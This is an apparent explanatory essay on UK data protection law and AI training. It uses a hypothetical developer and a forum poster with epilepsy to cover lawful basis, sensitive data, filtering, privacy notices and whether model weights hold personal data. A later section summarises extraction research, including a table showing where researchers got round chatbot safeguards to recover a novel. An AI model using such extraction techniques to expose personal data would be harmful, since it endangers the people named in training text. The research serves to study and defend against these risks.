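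The ICO or a court can reject the developer's reasoning, and the law puts the burden of demonstrating compliance on the company. A written legitimate interests assessment (LIA) makes that reasoning easier to challenge, because it ties the company to particular claims on a particular date. Apple's case suggests that this can work to some extent, since Apple agreed to add detail to a document it might otherwise have left unchanged.

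This reply is convincing for Larkmoor's strong LIA and fairly weak for the other one. An inspector could rerun the extraction test or ask to see the three training sets, but nobody can disprove a phrase like "robust safeguards". For the same reason, the necessity test probably constrains developers more than the balancing test. Comparing data sets can give a fairly clear answer, as it did for Larkmoor's extra 400 million pages, but two fair-minded people could disagree about whether it is acceptable that Larkmoor's model might reproduce 9,000 pages.

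Independent testing of safeguards and published summaries of LIAs, with trade secrets removed, would each answer part of the objection. Without them, the woman in Leeds cannot challenge how a developer has weighed her interests. She depends on the ICO to ask for the LIA and check the test results behind it.

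## Handling sensitive data in training sets

Article 9 of the UK GDPR prohibits processing special category data unless one of ten listed conditions applies. Legitimate interests is not one of them, so Larkmoor could pass all three legitimate interests tests and still have no right to train on the post from Leeds.

The law is stricter here because misuse of this data can do unusual damage. An employer who learned about the woman's epilepsy might pass her over for a job, and she would probably never find out why. Article 9 does not let each company decide whether its product is worth that risk. Larkmoor's trial with retailers and its extraction tests may strengthen its legitimate interests assessment, but they cannot replace an Article 9 condition.

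### Sensitive facts in ordinary text

Article 9 covers data "revealing" characteristics such as ethnic origin, religious beliefs or political opinions, and data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. Text can fall under it without stating these facts directly. A filter that searched for "gay" or "Muslim" would miss a hotel review in which a man thanks the staff for the anniversary cake they gave him and his husband, or a woman's complaint to her council that roadworks keep making her late for Friday prayers.

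In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation, and that Article 9 therefore applied. British courts may take account of that ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. Under the ICO's general guidance, whether an inference counts as special category data depends on how certain it is and whether the organisation is drawing it deliberately. The hotel review probably counts, since any reader can be almost sure of the reviewer's orientation. A surname that hints at someone's ethnic background probably does not, unless somebody uses it to sort people by ethnicity.

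A trained model can also draw inferences that someone reading a single page would not. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (draft, July 2026) warn that a model could infer more about a person by combining data about them with data about others. For example, somebody could paste twenty of a stranger's forum posts into a chatbot and ask what illnesses the writer might have. Checking each page separately before training would do little to prevent this.

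### Four conditions that might fit

Most of the ten conditions, such as those for employment law, legal claims and medical treatment, are irrelevant to scraping, but four might apply.

Explicit consent fails for much the same reason as ordinary consent, which is that the developer has no contact with the people concerned. The EDPB adds that people do not consent to scraping by putting their data on an open web page. The lack of a robots.txt file, the standard file that tells automated visitors what to leave alone on a site, does not count as consent either. Even if Larkmoor tracked down the woman in Leeds and she agreed, she could not agree for her brother. Explicit consent would work for a small project in which patients knowingly donated their own accounts of living with epilepsy.

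The most promising condition covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". It suits a candidate who describes her party membership on a campaign website. The woman's forum post is harder to classify because, although anyone could read it, she was writing to other people with epilepsy and may not have thought about who else might find it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice asked whether a person had clearly chosen, with full knowledge of the facts, to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. Her data might not meet that test, and her brother's certainly would not, because he published nothing. The same goes for anyone whose illness appears in a newspaper report or a friend's blog.

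To rely on this condition for a whole scrape, Larkmoor would need to know who wrote each passage, whom it describes and what the writer intended. It could perhaps establish this for a few thousand politicians' websites, but not for a billion pages.

The research condition looks easier for commercial developers to use in Britain than it once did, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes clear that scientific research can be commercial. The work must still reasonably count as scientific, and for special category data it must also be in the public interest. Researchers must use data that does not identify people wherever that would serve their purpose. A laboratory that trained a small model to study memorisation might qualify, but if it later sold the model, it would need to justify the commercial use separately. Larkmoor is building a product for retailers, and calling the engineering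 "research" would not change that.

In the UK, a developer cannot rely on substantial public interest simply by arguing that its model will benefit society. Its processing must normally fit one of the specific situations in Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018, such as preventing fraud or safeguarding children, and none of them covers training a general-purpose model. One covers support for people with a particular medical condition, but only by not-for-profit bodies, so a charity running the epilepsy forum might be able to use it but Larkmoor could not. Larkmoor might use another, on monitoring equality of opportunity, to check whether its model gives worse answers to customers from some ethnic groups. That would justify a limited test with suitable data, but not the original scrape.

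Each of the four could cover some pages or some projects. But a developer that scrapes widely has to collect and examine every page to find out which ones are covered, and collecting them already counts as processing.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an exception to the EU's version of Article 9 for developing and operating AI. Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting special category data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties.

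### The ICO's position in 2026

The ICO had for some time left open how developers should handle sensitive data in training sets. Mondaq's *UK Information Commissioner’s Office launches AI and biometrics strategy*, a commentary on the 2025 strategy, listed special category data among the grey areas that remained after the 2024 consultation, and noted that the strategy explicitly mentioned the use of such data in foundation models.

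According to DIGIT, the October 2026 report sets out how special category data "can be used lawfully", so the ICO evidently thinks some lawful use is possible. DIGIT does not say which Article 9 condition the ICO would accept, or whether the ICO treats data a developer collected by accident differently from data it collected deliberately. Larkmoor most needs these two answers, and the reports by Poireault, Stan and Privacy Laws & Business do not give them either.

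The practices reported in the coverage apply to all personal data. The ICO expects effective safeguards before and during collection, and expects them to improve afterwards as the technology does. None of the four publications reports a limit on how much sensitive data may remain after filtering.

Filtering health data does not give a developer an Article 9 condition for processing it, so this does not show that the ICO has approved scraping such data as long as it is filtered. The ICO also appealed to the government over the limits of the law, which would be a little odd if it thought an existing condition comfortably covered training, though it may have been thinking of other duties, such as data protection by design. Ministers could deal with the Article 9 problem without a new Act, because the Data Protection Act 2018 lets them add conditions to Schedule 1 by regulations that Parliament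 approves.

### The European route through a search-engine case

The EDPB has suggested a way for developers to do without a condition in some cases, based on *GC and Others*, a September 2019 Court of Justice ruling.

Four people had asked Google to remove links from searches for their names. One link led to a satirical video about a woman's supposed relationship with a mayor, and another to an article that named a man as a spokesman for the Church of Scientology. The others led to reports of criminal investigations and a conviction. Google refused, the French regulator declined to intervene, and France's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice how the ban on processing sensitive data applied to a search engine.

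The court held that the ban applies to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The operator is responsible for listing a page in the results for a person's name, and the ban takes effect through a check the operator makes when that person asks it to remove the link. Applying the ban in full from the moment of indexing would have made it very hard to run a search engine lawfully, because Google copies sensitive pages in bulk and usually cannot know whether a condition covers them.

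The EDPB considers that this reasoning can also be relevant when a developer scrapes sensitive data that it did not want. It calls such collection "incidental and residual", meaning that some data gets through even though the developer has taken measures to keep it out. The developer must show that four conditions hold in its particular case:

- what it does is similar in relevant ways to what a search engine does;
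- it processes special category data only incidentally and residually, never on purpose;
- it is difficult or impossible to assess whether the processing includes such data, and so to prevent its collection;
- it takes the measures within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities to stop the data from spreading.

The fourth condition requires the developer, before scraping, to define precise criteria, apply filters and exclude kinds of website that routinely contain sensitive material. If special category data still gets through, the developer must delete it as soon as it is found. A person asking for deletion only has to give a plausible indication that the data is sensitive. During development, the developer must test the model, make it resistant to attacks that extract training data, and filter its output. Once the model is in use, its output must be monitored continually and the filters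 tightened when sensitive data appears. The developer must also check regularly that these measures work and replace any that have fallen behind the state of the art.

For the woman in Leeds, this would mean that Larkmoor should have excluded the epilepsy forum from the start. If it had missed the forum, she could send Larkmoor a link to her post, which would surely be enough of an indication.

Law firms disagree about how far the draft goes. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* reads it as saying that residual processing is not necessarily unlawful without an Article 9 ground. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) is more cautious. It says an Article 9 condition "will be required" where a developer cannot prevent collection, although it calls the use of *GC and Others* a nuanced framework for incidental collection. The text fits Slaughter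 and May's reading better, because the EDPB requires an exception for "intended" scraping of such data and says that the ban otherwise applies only within the framework of the developer's capabilities. But the draft also says that *GC and Others* is no general exemption. A developer that fails any of the four conditions is subject to the full ban, so developers would be unwise to stop looking for an Article 9 condition. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, and the final wording may be different.

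### Whether a model is enough like a search engine

The comparison works fairly well for collection. A search engine and a developer both use programs to copy pages other people wrote, and neither can read all the pages first. A strict ban would make collection nearly impossible for both, for reasons that have little to do with any individual page.

The comparison with Google works much less well once a model has been trained. The court could let Google index first and check later because Google can remove a link when somebody complains. A developer has no equally simple remedy, and the EDPB accepts that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. It asks for output filters instead, which hide the information from ordinary users without removing it, and suggests that developers consider making models "unlearn" data as the techniques improve. The EDPB therefore requires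 developers to do much more than Google to keep sensitive data out, but accepts a weaker remedy if some gets in.

The two also serve different public interests. In *GC and Others* the court weighed the complainants' privacy against internet users' freedom to find information, which search engines largely exist to serve. A chatbot that searches the web and links to its sources has some claim to the same defence. Larkmoor's model answers questions about deliveries and refunds, so leaving posts about epilepsy out of its training data would not restrict anyone's freedom to find information. The draft requires "relevant similarities" with a search engine but does not list them, so developers could find the first condition the hardest to meet.

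Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for acknowledging that developers may not know what data they have collected and cannot easily remove it from a trained model, but argues that the requirements do not always account for these limits. This criticism seems partly right. A developer must show both that it could not tell what was in its data and that its measures effectively kept sensitive data out. It can do both by testing samples, but can then offer only an estimate.

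Despite these weaknesses, the argument has had some success in court. The Cologne court that refused to stop Meta's training in 2025 drew on *GC and Others* when it dealt with sensitive data about third parties in users' posts.

Jameson lists the treatment of special category data among the differences between British and EU guidance. The EDPB's guidelines do not bind the ICO, so a developer that meets all four conditions for its European users cannot assume that it has satisfied the British regulator. The ICO was unimpressed by the comparison with search engines in December 2024, but it was discussing legitimate interests and may see Article 9 differently. The court decided *GC and Others* before EU rulings stopped binding the UK, so the judgment remains part of British case law, although the higher courts can depart from it. A developer could therefore rely on it in a British court whatever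 the ICO thought of the EDPB's draft.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose Larkmoor goes back to its original scrape of 1 billion pages, from before it dropped the forums, and 5 million of those pages (0.5%) contain special category data. It runs a filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other pages.

| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with special category data | 4.75 million | 250,000 | 5 million |
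| Other pages | 9.95 million | 985.05 million | 995 million |
| All pages | 14.7 million | 985.3 million | 1 billion |

The filter leaves 250,000 sensitive pages in the training set, or about one page in every 4,000. It also removes almost 10 million pages that contain no special category data. Only about a third of the pages it removes are sensitive, because harmless pages are so much more common that even a 1% error rate produces more false alarms than correct detections.

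Larkmoor could make the filter stricter. If it then caught 99% of the sensitive pages but wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would still miss 50,000 sensitive pages and would discard nearly 50 million harmless ones. More than nine in ten of the removed pages would be harmless.

Larkmoor could instead run several filters in succession. If each caught 95% of the remaining sensitive pages, Larkmoor would need six filters before it could expect fewer than one sensitive page to survive. If each also wrongly removed 1% of the remaining harmless pages, the six would together remove about 58 million of them. These estimates are too optimistic because they assume that each filter makes different mistakes, whereas filters that work in similar ways tend to miss the same pages, such as the hotel review that mentions a husband.

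No realistic filter, then, could satisfy a rule that allows no sensitive data to remain. Such a rule would be even harsher than the figure of 250,000 suggests. Larkmoor can exclude known health sites in advance, but it has to download other pages before its filter can read them. By then it has already collected the sensitive ones, so a strict reading of Article 9 makes all 5 million pages a problem, including those Larkmoor deletes a minute later. The Court of Justice went further in the 2023 Meta case, holding that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban, unless an exception applies.

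A rule like this gives developers little reward for care. A developer that removes 95% of the sensitive pages still breaks it, as does one that removes none, and can only hope for a smaller fine. The EDPB's approach gives developers a better reason to filter, because their effort can determine whether the processing is lawful. Its weakness is that it sets no threshold for what counts as "residual". Larkmoor still has a quarter of a million sensitive pages, which are only 5% of the sensitive pages it started with and 0.025% of the training set, but many are about people who have no idea that Larkmoor exists.

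Larkmoor would also struggle to prove that its filter catches 95%. In a random sample of 10,000 pages, only about 50 would contain special category data. If the filter caught 48 of those, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to over 99%, so between roughly 25,000 and 690,000 sensitive pages might remain. To find 1,000 sensitive pages for a more precise test, staff would have to check about 200,000 pages, and reading strangers' accounts of their illnesses and beliefs would itself be processing under Article 9.

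Filters that recognise phone numbers by their format, which the EDPB suggests for scraped data, cannot detect information about health or religion, so Larkmoor needs software that judges what a passage means. That software will be more likely to wrongly remove a hospital's page explaining epilepsy drugs than a page about garden furniture, because the hospital's page looks more like the woman's post, even though it names no patient and is not personal data. Removing too many such pages could make a general-purpose chatbot worse at answering questions from people with epilepsy.

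Research on a cruder kind of filter suggests that filtering out sensitive data could also remove harmless pages by or about particular groups. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined a widely used collection of web text. Its makers had deleted every page containing a word from a list of mostly obscene terms. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were among the most likely to be removed. The filter also removed about 42% of the documents in African American English, against about 6% of those in white-aligned English. Modern filters that judge meaning should do better than a word list, and the study did not measure how well they catch health data. Its results are still a reason for developers to report whose pages their filters wrongly remove, as well as how many sensitive pages they miss.

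## Telling people that their data is used

People whose pages Larkmoor's filters miss will not know about it unless the company tells them. The UK GDPR requires this, under Article 13 for data collected from the person and under Article 14 for data from any other source, such as a licensed archive or another user's conversation.

### What a notice must contain and when it is due

The two articles require nearly the same information. The company must give its name and contact details, its purposes and lawful basis, the recipients of the data, any transfers abroad, and how long it will keep the data. If it relies on legitimate interests, it must say what they are. It must also set out people's rights, including the right to complain to the ICO. Article 14 adds the categories of personal data and their source, which a person would most need to know if their data had been scraped.

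A company must give an Article 13 notice when it collects the data. Under Article 14, it has a reasonable period of up to one month, or less if it contacts the person or passes the data on sooner. The month starts when the company scrapes the data, so a developer that scraped pages in May and published its first notice with the finished model in December would be about six months late.

Both articles also require a new notice before a company uses data for a new purpose. This affects chatbot companies that kept conversations to run the service and later decide to train on them. In a toolkit for data protection audits, the ICO advises organisations whose purposes are unclear at the start to update their notices as the purposes become clearer, and to actively tell people about the updates.

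### Account holders, authors and people mentioned by others

Account holders are the easiest people to inform, because a developer can show them a message before they type anything and email them when its practices change. It may still explain those practices badly.

The woman in Leeds is harder to reach because she posted on a forum and has no account with the developer. The forum's privacy notice does not help, since it was written for the forum's purposes and could not have named a company that scraped the site years later. If she happened to read the privacy notice on the developer's website, and it described the sources well enough for her to recognise the forum, she could work out that her post might be in the training set.

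Her brother could not do even that, because he did not write the post and may not know it exists. A complete list of scraped websites would not help him. A teacher whose colleague types her name into a chatbot is in a similar position. The developer can warn the colleague about entering other people's details, but it has no way to notify the teacher.

To tell everyone in its training data that their data is used, a developer would have to identify them by linking usernames to real names and finding current addresses. This would intrude on people far more than the original scrape did. Under Article 11 of the UK GDPR, a company does not have to collect extra information to identify people if its only purpose is to comply with the regulation.

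A safer option is to let people search the data themselves. Since 2022, the website Have I Been Trained? has let people search a large public collection of scraped images that developers have used for training. For text, a public search by name would help stalkers, but a tool that only confirmed whether an exact sentence was in the collection would be less dangerous. This tool would help the woman if she remembered her wording, but it wouldn't help her brother.

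### The exemption for disproportionate effort

A company does not have to inform people individually under Article 14 if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Article 13 has no such general exemption, so a developer cannot avoid telling its own users on those grounds.

Larkmoor's filtered scrape contains about 30 million pages with personal data. If its staff needed five minutes to trace and contact one person for each page, the work would take 2.5 million hours, or about 1,500 people working for a year. They would be unable to find many of the people. Larkmoor would very probably qualify for the exemption, and European regulators have accepted in principle that developers can use it for scraped data. Mondaq's *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report* notes that the EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT took this view, provided developers met the exemption's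 requirements.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote this part of Article 14. Whether the effort is disproportionate now depends on, among other things, the number of people, the age of the data and any appropriate safeguards. The change is modest, because these three factors previously appeared only in the regulation's recitals, which guide interpretation. One awkward consequence is that the more people's data a company scrapes, the more easily it can claim the exemption. The words "among other things" mean that how seriously the processing affects people can also count, and the ICO tells organisations in its toolkit to use a data protection impact assessment to balance the effort against people's rights and freedoms.

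The Act also added an exemption to Article 13 for companies that reuse data they collected directly, but only for research, archiving or statistics. Training a commercial chatbot would not ordinarily qualify. Privacy Laws & Business (2026) reported in July that the ICO was updating its guidance on the research rules to match the Act.

British tribunals have considered the duty in a case about the credit reference agency Experian, which used data from public registers in its marketing business. In 2023 a tribunal found that Experian should have notified about 5.3 million people. Because of the cost, it did not make the company write to them all, but it required notices for people in the same position in future. The ICO appealed and lost in 2024. Experian had names and postal addresses, so the case is a warning mainly to developers who could reach people fairly easily. For example, a developer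 that licenses a forum's archive could use the contract to require the forum's owner, who has the members' email addresses, to write to them.

The exemption removes only the duty to contact people individually. A developer that relies on it must still take appropriate measures to protect people's rights and interests, including publishing the information. In its 2024 consultation chapter on individual rights, the ICO said it thought developers should publish specific information about their sources, the types of data, and their purposes and lawful basis, and should give people a prominent way to exercise their rights. It warned that a phrase like "publicly accessible information" was unlikely to help people understand whether their data was included.

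Regulators can ask for more than a web page. In April 2023, the Italian authority required OpenAI to run an information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online as a condition of ChatGPT's return. A campaign like that could reach the brother, although he could learn from it only that the company trains on data about people like him.

### What the ICO found in 2024 and 2026

In December 2024, the ICO said it had found a serious lack of transparency that was damaging public trust in AI. The coverage of its October 2026 report contains no equally blunt statement, so readers again have to infer the gaps in transparency from what companies agreed to fix.

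Apple will add its purposes and safeguards to both its privacy documentation and its legitimate interests assessment, according to Privacy Laws & Business, so both presumably had the same gaps. Article 14 does not require a notice to include safeguards, so the ICO seems to have obtained slightly more than the minimum. Safeguards are still relevant to a developer that claims disproportionate effort, because the Act now makes them one of the factors in judging that claim.

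Anthropic's policy for non-users now separates the stages of development, as the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* did in 2024. This helps readers because a developer may use scraped pages at one stage and customers' conversations at another, and someone might mind one much more than the other.

Privacy Laws & Business, DIGIT, Stan and Poireault all mention clearer information or give examples of it, but surprisingly, none reports a promise to name the websites or datasets a developer used. The ICO had singled out vague descriptions of sources in 2024. Developers have commercial reasons to resist naming their sources, because a list would help competitors and could help publishers sue for copyright infringement.

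Practice has therefore changed, but it is hard to say how much. Judging by the two published examples, people without accounts can expect a better explanation of why a developer uses personal data, but they are not much closer to finding out whether the developer has theirs.

### Independent measures of disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each listed fact a company publicly disclosed about how it built its main model, what the model can do or how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was one of the areas where companies disclosed least.

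| Company on the ICO's list | Score out of 100, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |

The index did not score the other four companies on the ICO's list that year. IBM, which is not on the list, scored 95, so a company can disclose far more than these six did and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other companies, so disclosure may be less risky for it.

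The fall is partly due to the researchers introducing new indicators and adding companies in 2025, and many indicators are irrelevant to privacy. A developer could gain points by publishing how much computing power it used, but the woman in Leeds would learn nothing about her data from that. The index also came out ten months before the ICO's announcement, so it missed any improvements made after it was published. It is still decent evidence that the industry was not becoming more open of its own accord while the ICO was supervising it.

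*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, using a coding scheme based mainly on Californian privacy law. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The policies often lacked essential information about what the companies did. These were American policies, and British versions may be better, but they were addressed to account holders, the people a developer can most easily inform.

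Laws elsewhere have begun to require some of the missing detail. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary, and the European Commission's template asks large developers to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. Anyone in Britain can read these summaries, but a small epilepsy forum would probably fall outside the top 10%, so the people who posted there wouldn't learn that their posts had been used.

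### A vague notice and an adequate one

Larkmoor could describe its training like this:

> We may use information from publicly available sources and trusted partners to develop and improve our products, including our AI models. We apply appropriate safeguards. You may have legal rights, and you can contact us to find out more.

Below is an adequate notice for the same processing. Bold type marks the information that the first one lacks.

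> **Larkmoor Ltd** trains a language model **that helps British retailers answer customers' written questions**. We may hold information about you **even if you have never used our products, because you or someone else posted it on a public website**.
>
> **In May 2026** we copied pages from **help sites, forums and news sites. You can search the full list here.** The pages can include **names, usernames, jobs and opinions**. **We leave out health forums and filter other pages for sensitive information. In tests, the filter missed about 5% of sensitive pages.**
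>
> **We use these pages only in pre-training, when the model learns general language. For fine-tuning we use examples written by our staff. We do not train on shoppers' messages.**
>
> **Our lawful basis is legitimate interests: ours in selling the product, and retailers' in replying faster. A hosting company in the UK stores the pages for us, and we delete them after two years. The model may retain some text. In tests it completed personal details from 3 in every 10,000 pages we sampled.**
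>
> You can **ask for a copy of your data, ask us to correct, restrict or erase it, or object to its use. You do not need an account. Training starts on 1 September 2026, and until then we will leave you out without asking for a reason.** Contact **our data protection officer at the address below. You can also complain to us or to the ICO.**

The second notice is about five times as long, but most people could read it in under two minutes. Its most useful addition is probably the searchable list. The woman in Leeds could use it to find out that her forum was not included, whereas with the first notice she would have to guess. If she had also posted about her epilepsy on a gardening forum that was on the list, she would know where to look and how long she had to act.

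Article 14 does not require Larkmoor to publish the test results, and the company might reasonably fear bad publicity from admitting to a 5% miss rate when its competitors publish nothing. But a reader deciding whether to object would want to know the miss rate, because "appropriate safeguards" could describe a filter that misses 5% or one that misses 80%.

The second notice would not help the woman's brother much. He would learn from its first paragraph that somebody else may have posted about him, but only if he read it.

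### Whether notices protect anyone

People are unlikely to seek out a notice on the website of an AI company they have never dealt with, since they rarely read even the notices put in front of them when they join a service. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a document that should have taken about half an hour. Nearly everyone missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child.

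People cannot use their other rights without this information. This is the usual reply, and it also appears in SCL's summary of the ICO's 2024 conclusions. It makes notices necessary but not sufficient. If one person in a million reads a notice, nearly everyone is still unable to use their other rights.

A notice can work even when very few people read it. Most users presumably ignored Meta's notification in 2024 that it would train on their public posts, but the privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven European countries. Meta then paused its plans, which benefited everyone, including people who had never opened the notification. Journalists and forum moderators can also read notices on other people's behalf. A moderator who found their epilepsy forum on Larkmoor's list could warn every member and ask Larkmoor to leave out the whole site.

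This only works if the notice is specific, because a campaigner can't act on "publicly available sources". A specific notice also gives a company a reason to be accurate. Once Larkmoor has published that it excludes health forums, anyone who gets its model to reproduce a post from one has evidence that the statement was wrong.

The ICO is also planning a "how to" guide to help the public make informed decisions about how online AI tools use their data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*. The article also lists a resource on transparency for small businesses and public bodies that buy AI products. This could be more effective than the guide, because a council can refuse to buy from a supplier that will not explain its training data. The guide will be most useful to people who use AI tools and have settings to change. For people like the brother, who have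 no account and don't know that anyone has written about them, what the developer filters out before training matters much more than what it publishes afterwards.

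## What a trained model holds, and how to answer requests to erase or object

Suppose the woman in Leeds also mentioned her epilepsy on a gardening forum, Larkmoor's filter missed the post, and Larkmoor trained its model on the post in September 2026. In November she finds the forum on Larkmoor's list and asks the company to erase her data. Larkmoor can delete its copy of the page the same day. Whether it must also act on the model depends on whether the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are personal data.

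If the weights contain her data, her right to erasure covers them too, and Larkmoor passes on information about her health whenever it gives a customer a copy of the model. If they do not, Larkmoor has little left to do after deleting the page except deal with anything its chatbot produces about her.

### How text stays in the weights

During training, each passage changes a huge number of the model's weights by tiny amounts, and hundreds of millions of other pages change the same weights. The model doesn't store the post as a separate record, and most passages only slightly affect how it handles English.

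To reproduce a memorised passage from its opening words, a model has to get every following fragment right, so the probabilities multiply. A model with a 90% chance of getting each fragment right will reproduce 50 in a row about once in 200 attempts. At 99%, it will succeed about three times in five.

Repetition in the training data is one of the main causes of such high probabilities. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (2022) that a passage appearing ten times in the training data showed up in models' output about 1,000 times as often as one appearing once.

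*How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could store roughly 32 gigabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, one of which is that size, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or something like 60,000 gigabytes of text. The comparison is rough, because the researchers measured much smaller models and text can be compressed, but it suggests that such a model keeps only a small part of its training text word for word. The legal difficulty is that this small part may include passages about real people.

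### Whether the weights are personal data

The data protection authority in Hamburg took the most developer-friendly view. In a discussion paper of July 2024, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, it argued that language models do not store personal data, because they hold fragments of words and the mathematical relationships between them, and a fragment on its own does not relate to any person. On this view, people have rights over the training set and over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. The paper also concluded that a company could lawfully use a model even if the developer had broken the law in training it.

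The weakness of this argument is that a compressed photograph also consists of numbers that look nothing like a face, and it is still personal data because software can restore the picture. Whether the numbers are personal data depends on whether somebody can get the information back out. The Hamburg authority did consider attacks that extract training data, but thought they might take disproportionate effort, in which case the law could disregard them.

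The EDPB rejected a general rule of this kind five months later, in Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model built to provide information about particular people cannot be anonymous. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, and the likelihood that a user could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB told regulators to examine how the developer chose and cleaned its data, what it did during training to limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted current attacks. Without adequate documentation, a developer may be unable to show that its model is anonymous.

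The British position in 2024 was close to this. Some developers had told the ICO that their models do not store personal data. The ICO replied that generative models may embed training data in a retrievable form, and promised more work on when this happens. According to Osborne Clarke, developers therefore must not treat a model as anonymous unless they can demonstrate that nobody can identify individuals from it.

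DIGIT and Stan report that the ICO's October 2026 document sets out a position on whether foundation models can contain personal data, but neither gives the position or the reasoning behind it. The ICO has most likely kept its view that some models do, and that each developer has to show that its own does not. In the same announcement, the ICO warned that people can extract personal data from models, so it is very unlikely to have concluded that models never contain any.

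Courts have disagreed about a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics because users could get the lyrics out with simple requests. The same month, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stability AI's image generator were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs because the weights did not store or reproduce the photographs. These rulings do not decide what counts as personal data, but they suggest that much depends on evidence about the particular model.

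### What researchers have recovered from models

Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues provided some of the first such evidence in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They checked 1,800 outputs that looked likely to be memorised and confirmed that 604 were, including 32 with contact details such as phone numbers.

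Commercial chatbots were also vulnerable, even though developers train them to behave more carefully. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details.

More recent studies have mostly used books, because researchers can compare a model's output with a known text. Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), tested more than a dozen models that anyone can download. They gave each model 50 consecutive word fragments from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. For Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was above one half for about 42%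 of the first Harry Potter novel. To reach one half, a model must give each correct fragment an average probability of about 98.6%. But even the largest models had not memorised most of the books.

*Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the same novel each of four commercial models reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word blocks.

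| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Did the researchers have to get round safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Developers have since replaced all four models with newer ones.

These rates are a very poor guide to the woman's chances of appearing in a chatbot's answers, because the web is full of copies of and quotations from Harry Potter, whereas her post probably appears once or twice. However, the studies seriously weaken the Hamburg authority's argument. A file from which somebody can recover most of a novel stores text in any ordinary sense, and in two of the four cases the researchers did not need to get around any safeguards.

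Private text is most at risk when it repeats, which helps explain the ICO's concern about email signatures, API keys and passwords. An email signature appears at the bottom of every message its owner sends to a public mailing list. One of the passages that Nasr and colleagues recovered from ChatGPT was a real person's signature, with phone numbers. Poireault reports that attackers could use signatures, keys and passwords to break into systems and reach further information.

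Keys and passwords are also common in scraped text. In February 2025 the security company Truffle Security reported finding almost 12,000 that still worked in a single snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. One key appeared more than 57,000 times. A key may not be personal data in itself, but it could open an account that holds thousands of people's records. The owner can cancel a leaked key, whereas the woman has no similar remedy for a leaked diagnosis.

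Larkmoor's own test shows how hard the EDPB's standard is to apply. Its model completed personal details from three of 10,000 sampled pages containing such details, a risk of 0.03% for any one page. At that rate, it could complete details from about 9,000 of the 30 million training pages that contain personal data, so it almost certainly contains somebody's data. The EDPB gives no threshold and does not clearly say whether to assess the risk for each page or across the whole training set. Assessing the whole set seems closer to the law, because information about one identifiable person is personal data however many other people's details the model cannot reproduce. Larkmoor should therefore assume that its weights contain some personal data, even though it cannot list the people concerned.

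### Access

The woman might start by asking for a copy of her data. Larkmoor would normally have a month to make a reasonable and proportionate search and reply.

Larkmoor can easily search the raw dataset if it has indexed it. But she signed the post with only her first name, and searching for that would return thousands of other people's pages. The UK GDPR partly excuses a company that cannot identify the person making a request, but Slaughter and May notes that the ICO allows this only after a case-by-case assessment. The company must then tell the person that it cannot identify them and offer easy ways to provide more information. A link to her post would be enough to find it. Larkmoor would also need some assurance that she wrote it, perhaps a message from her forum account, to avoid sending her medical details to someone else.

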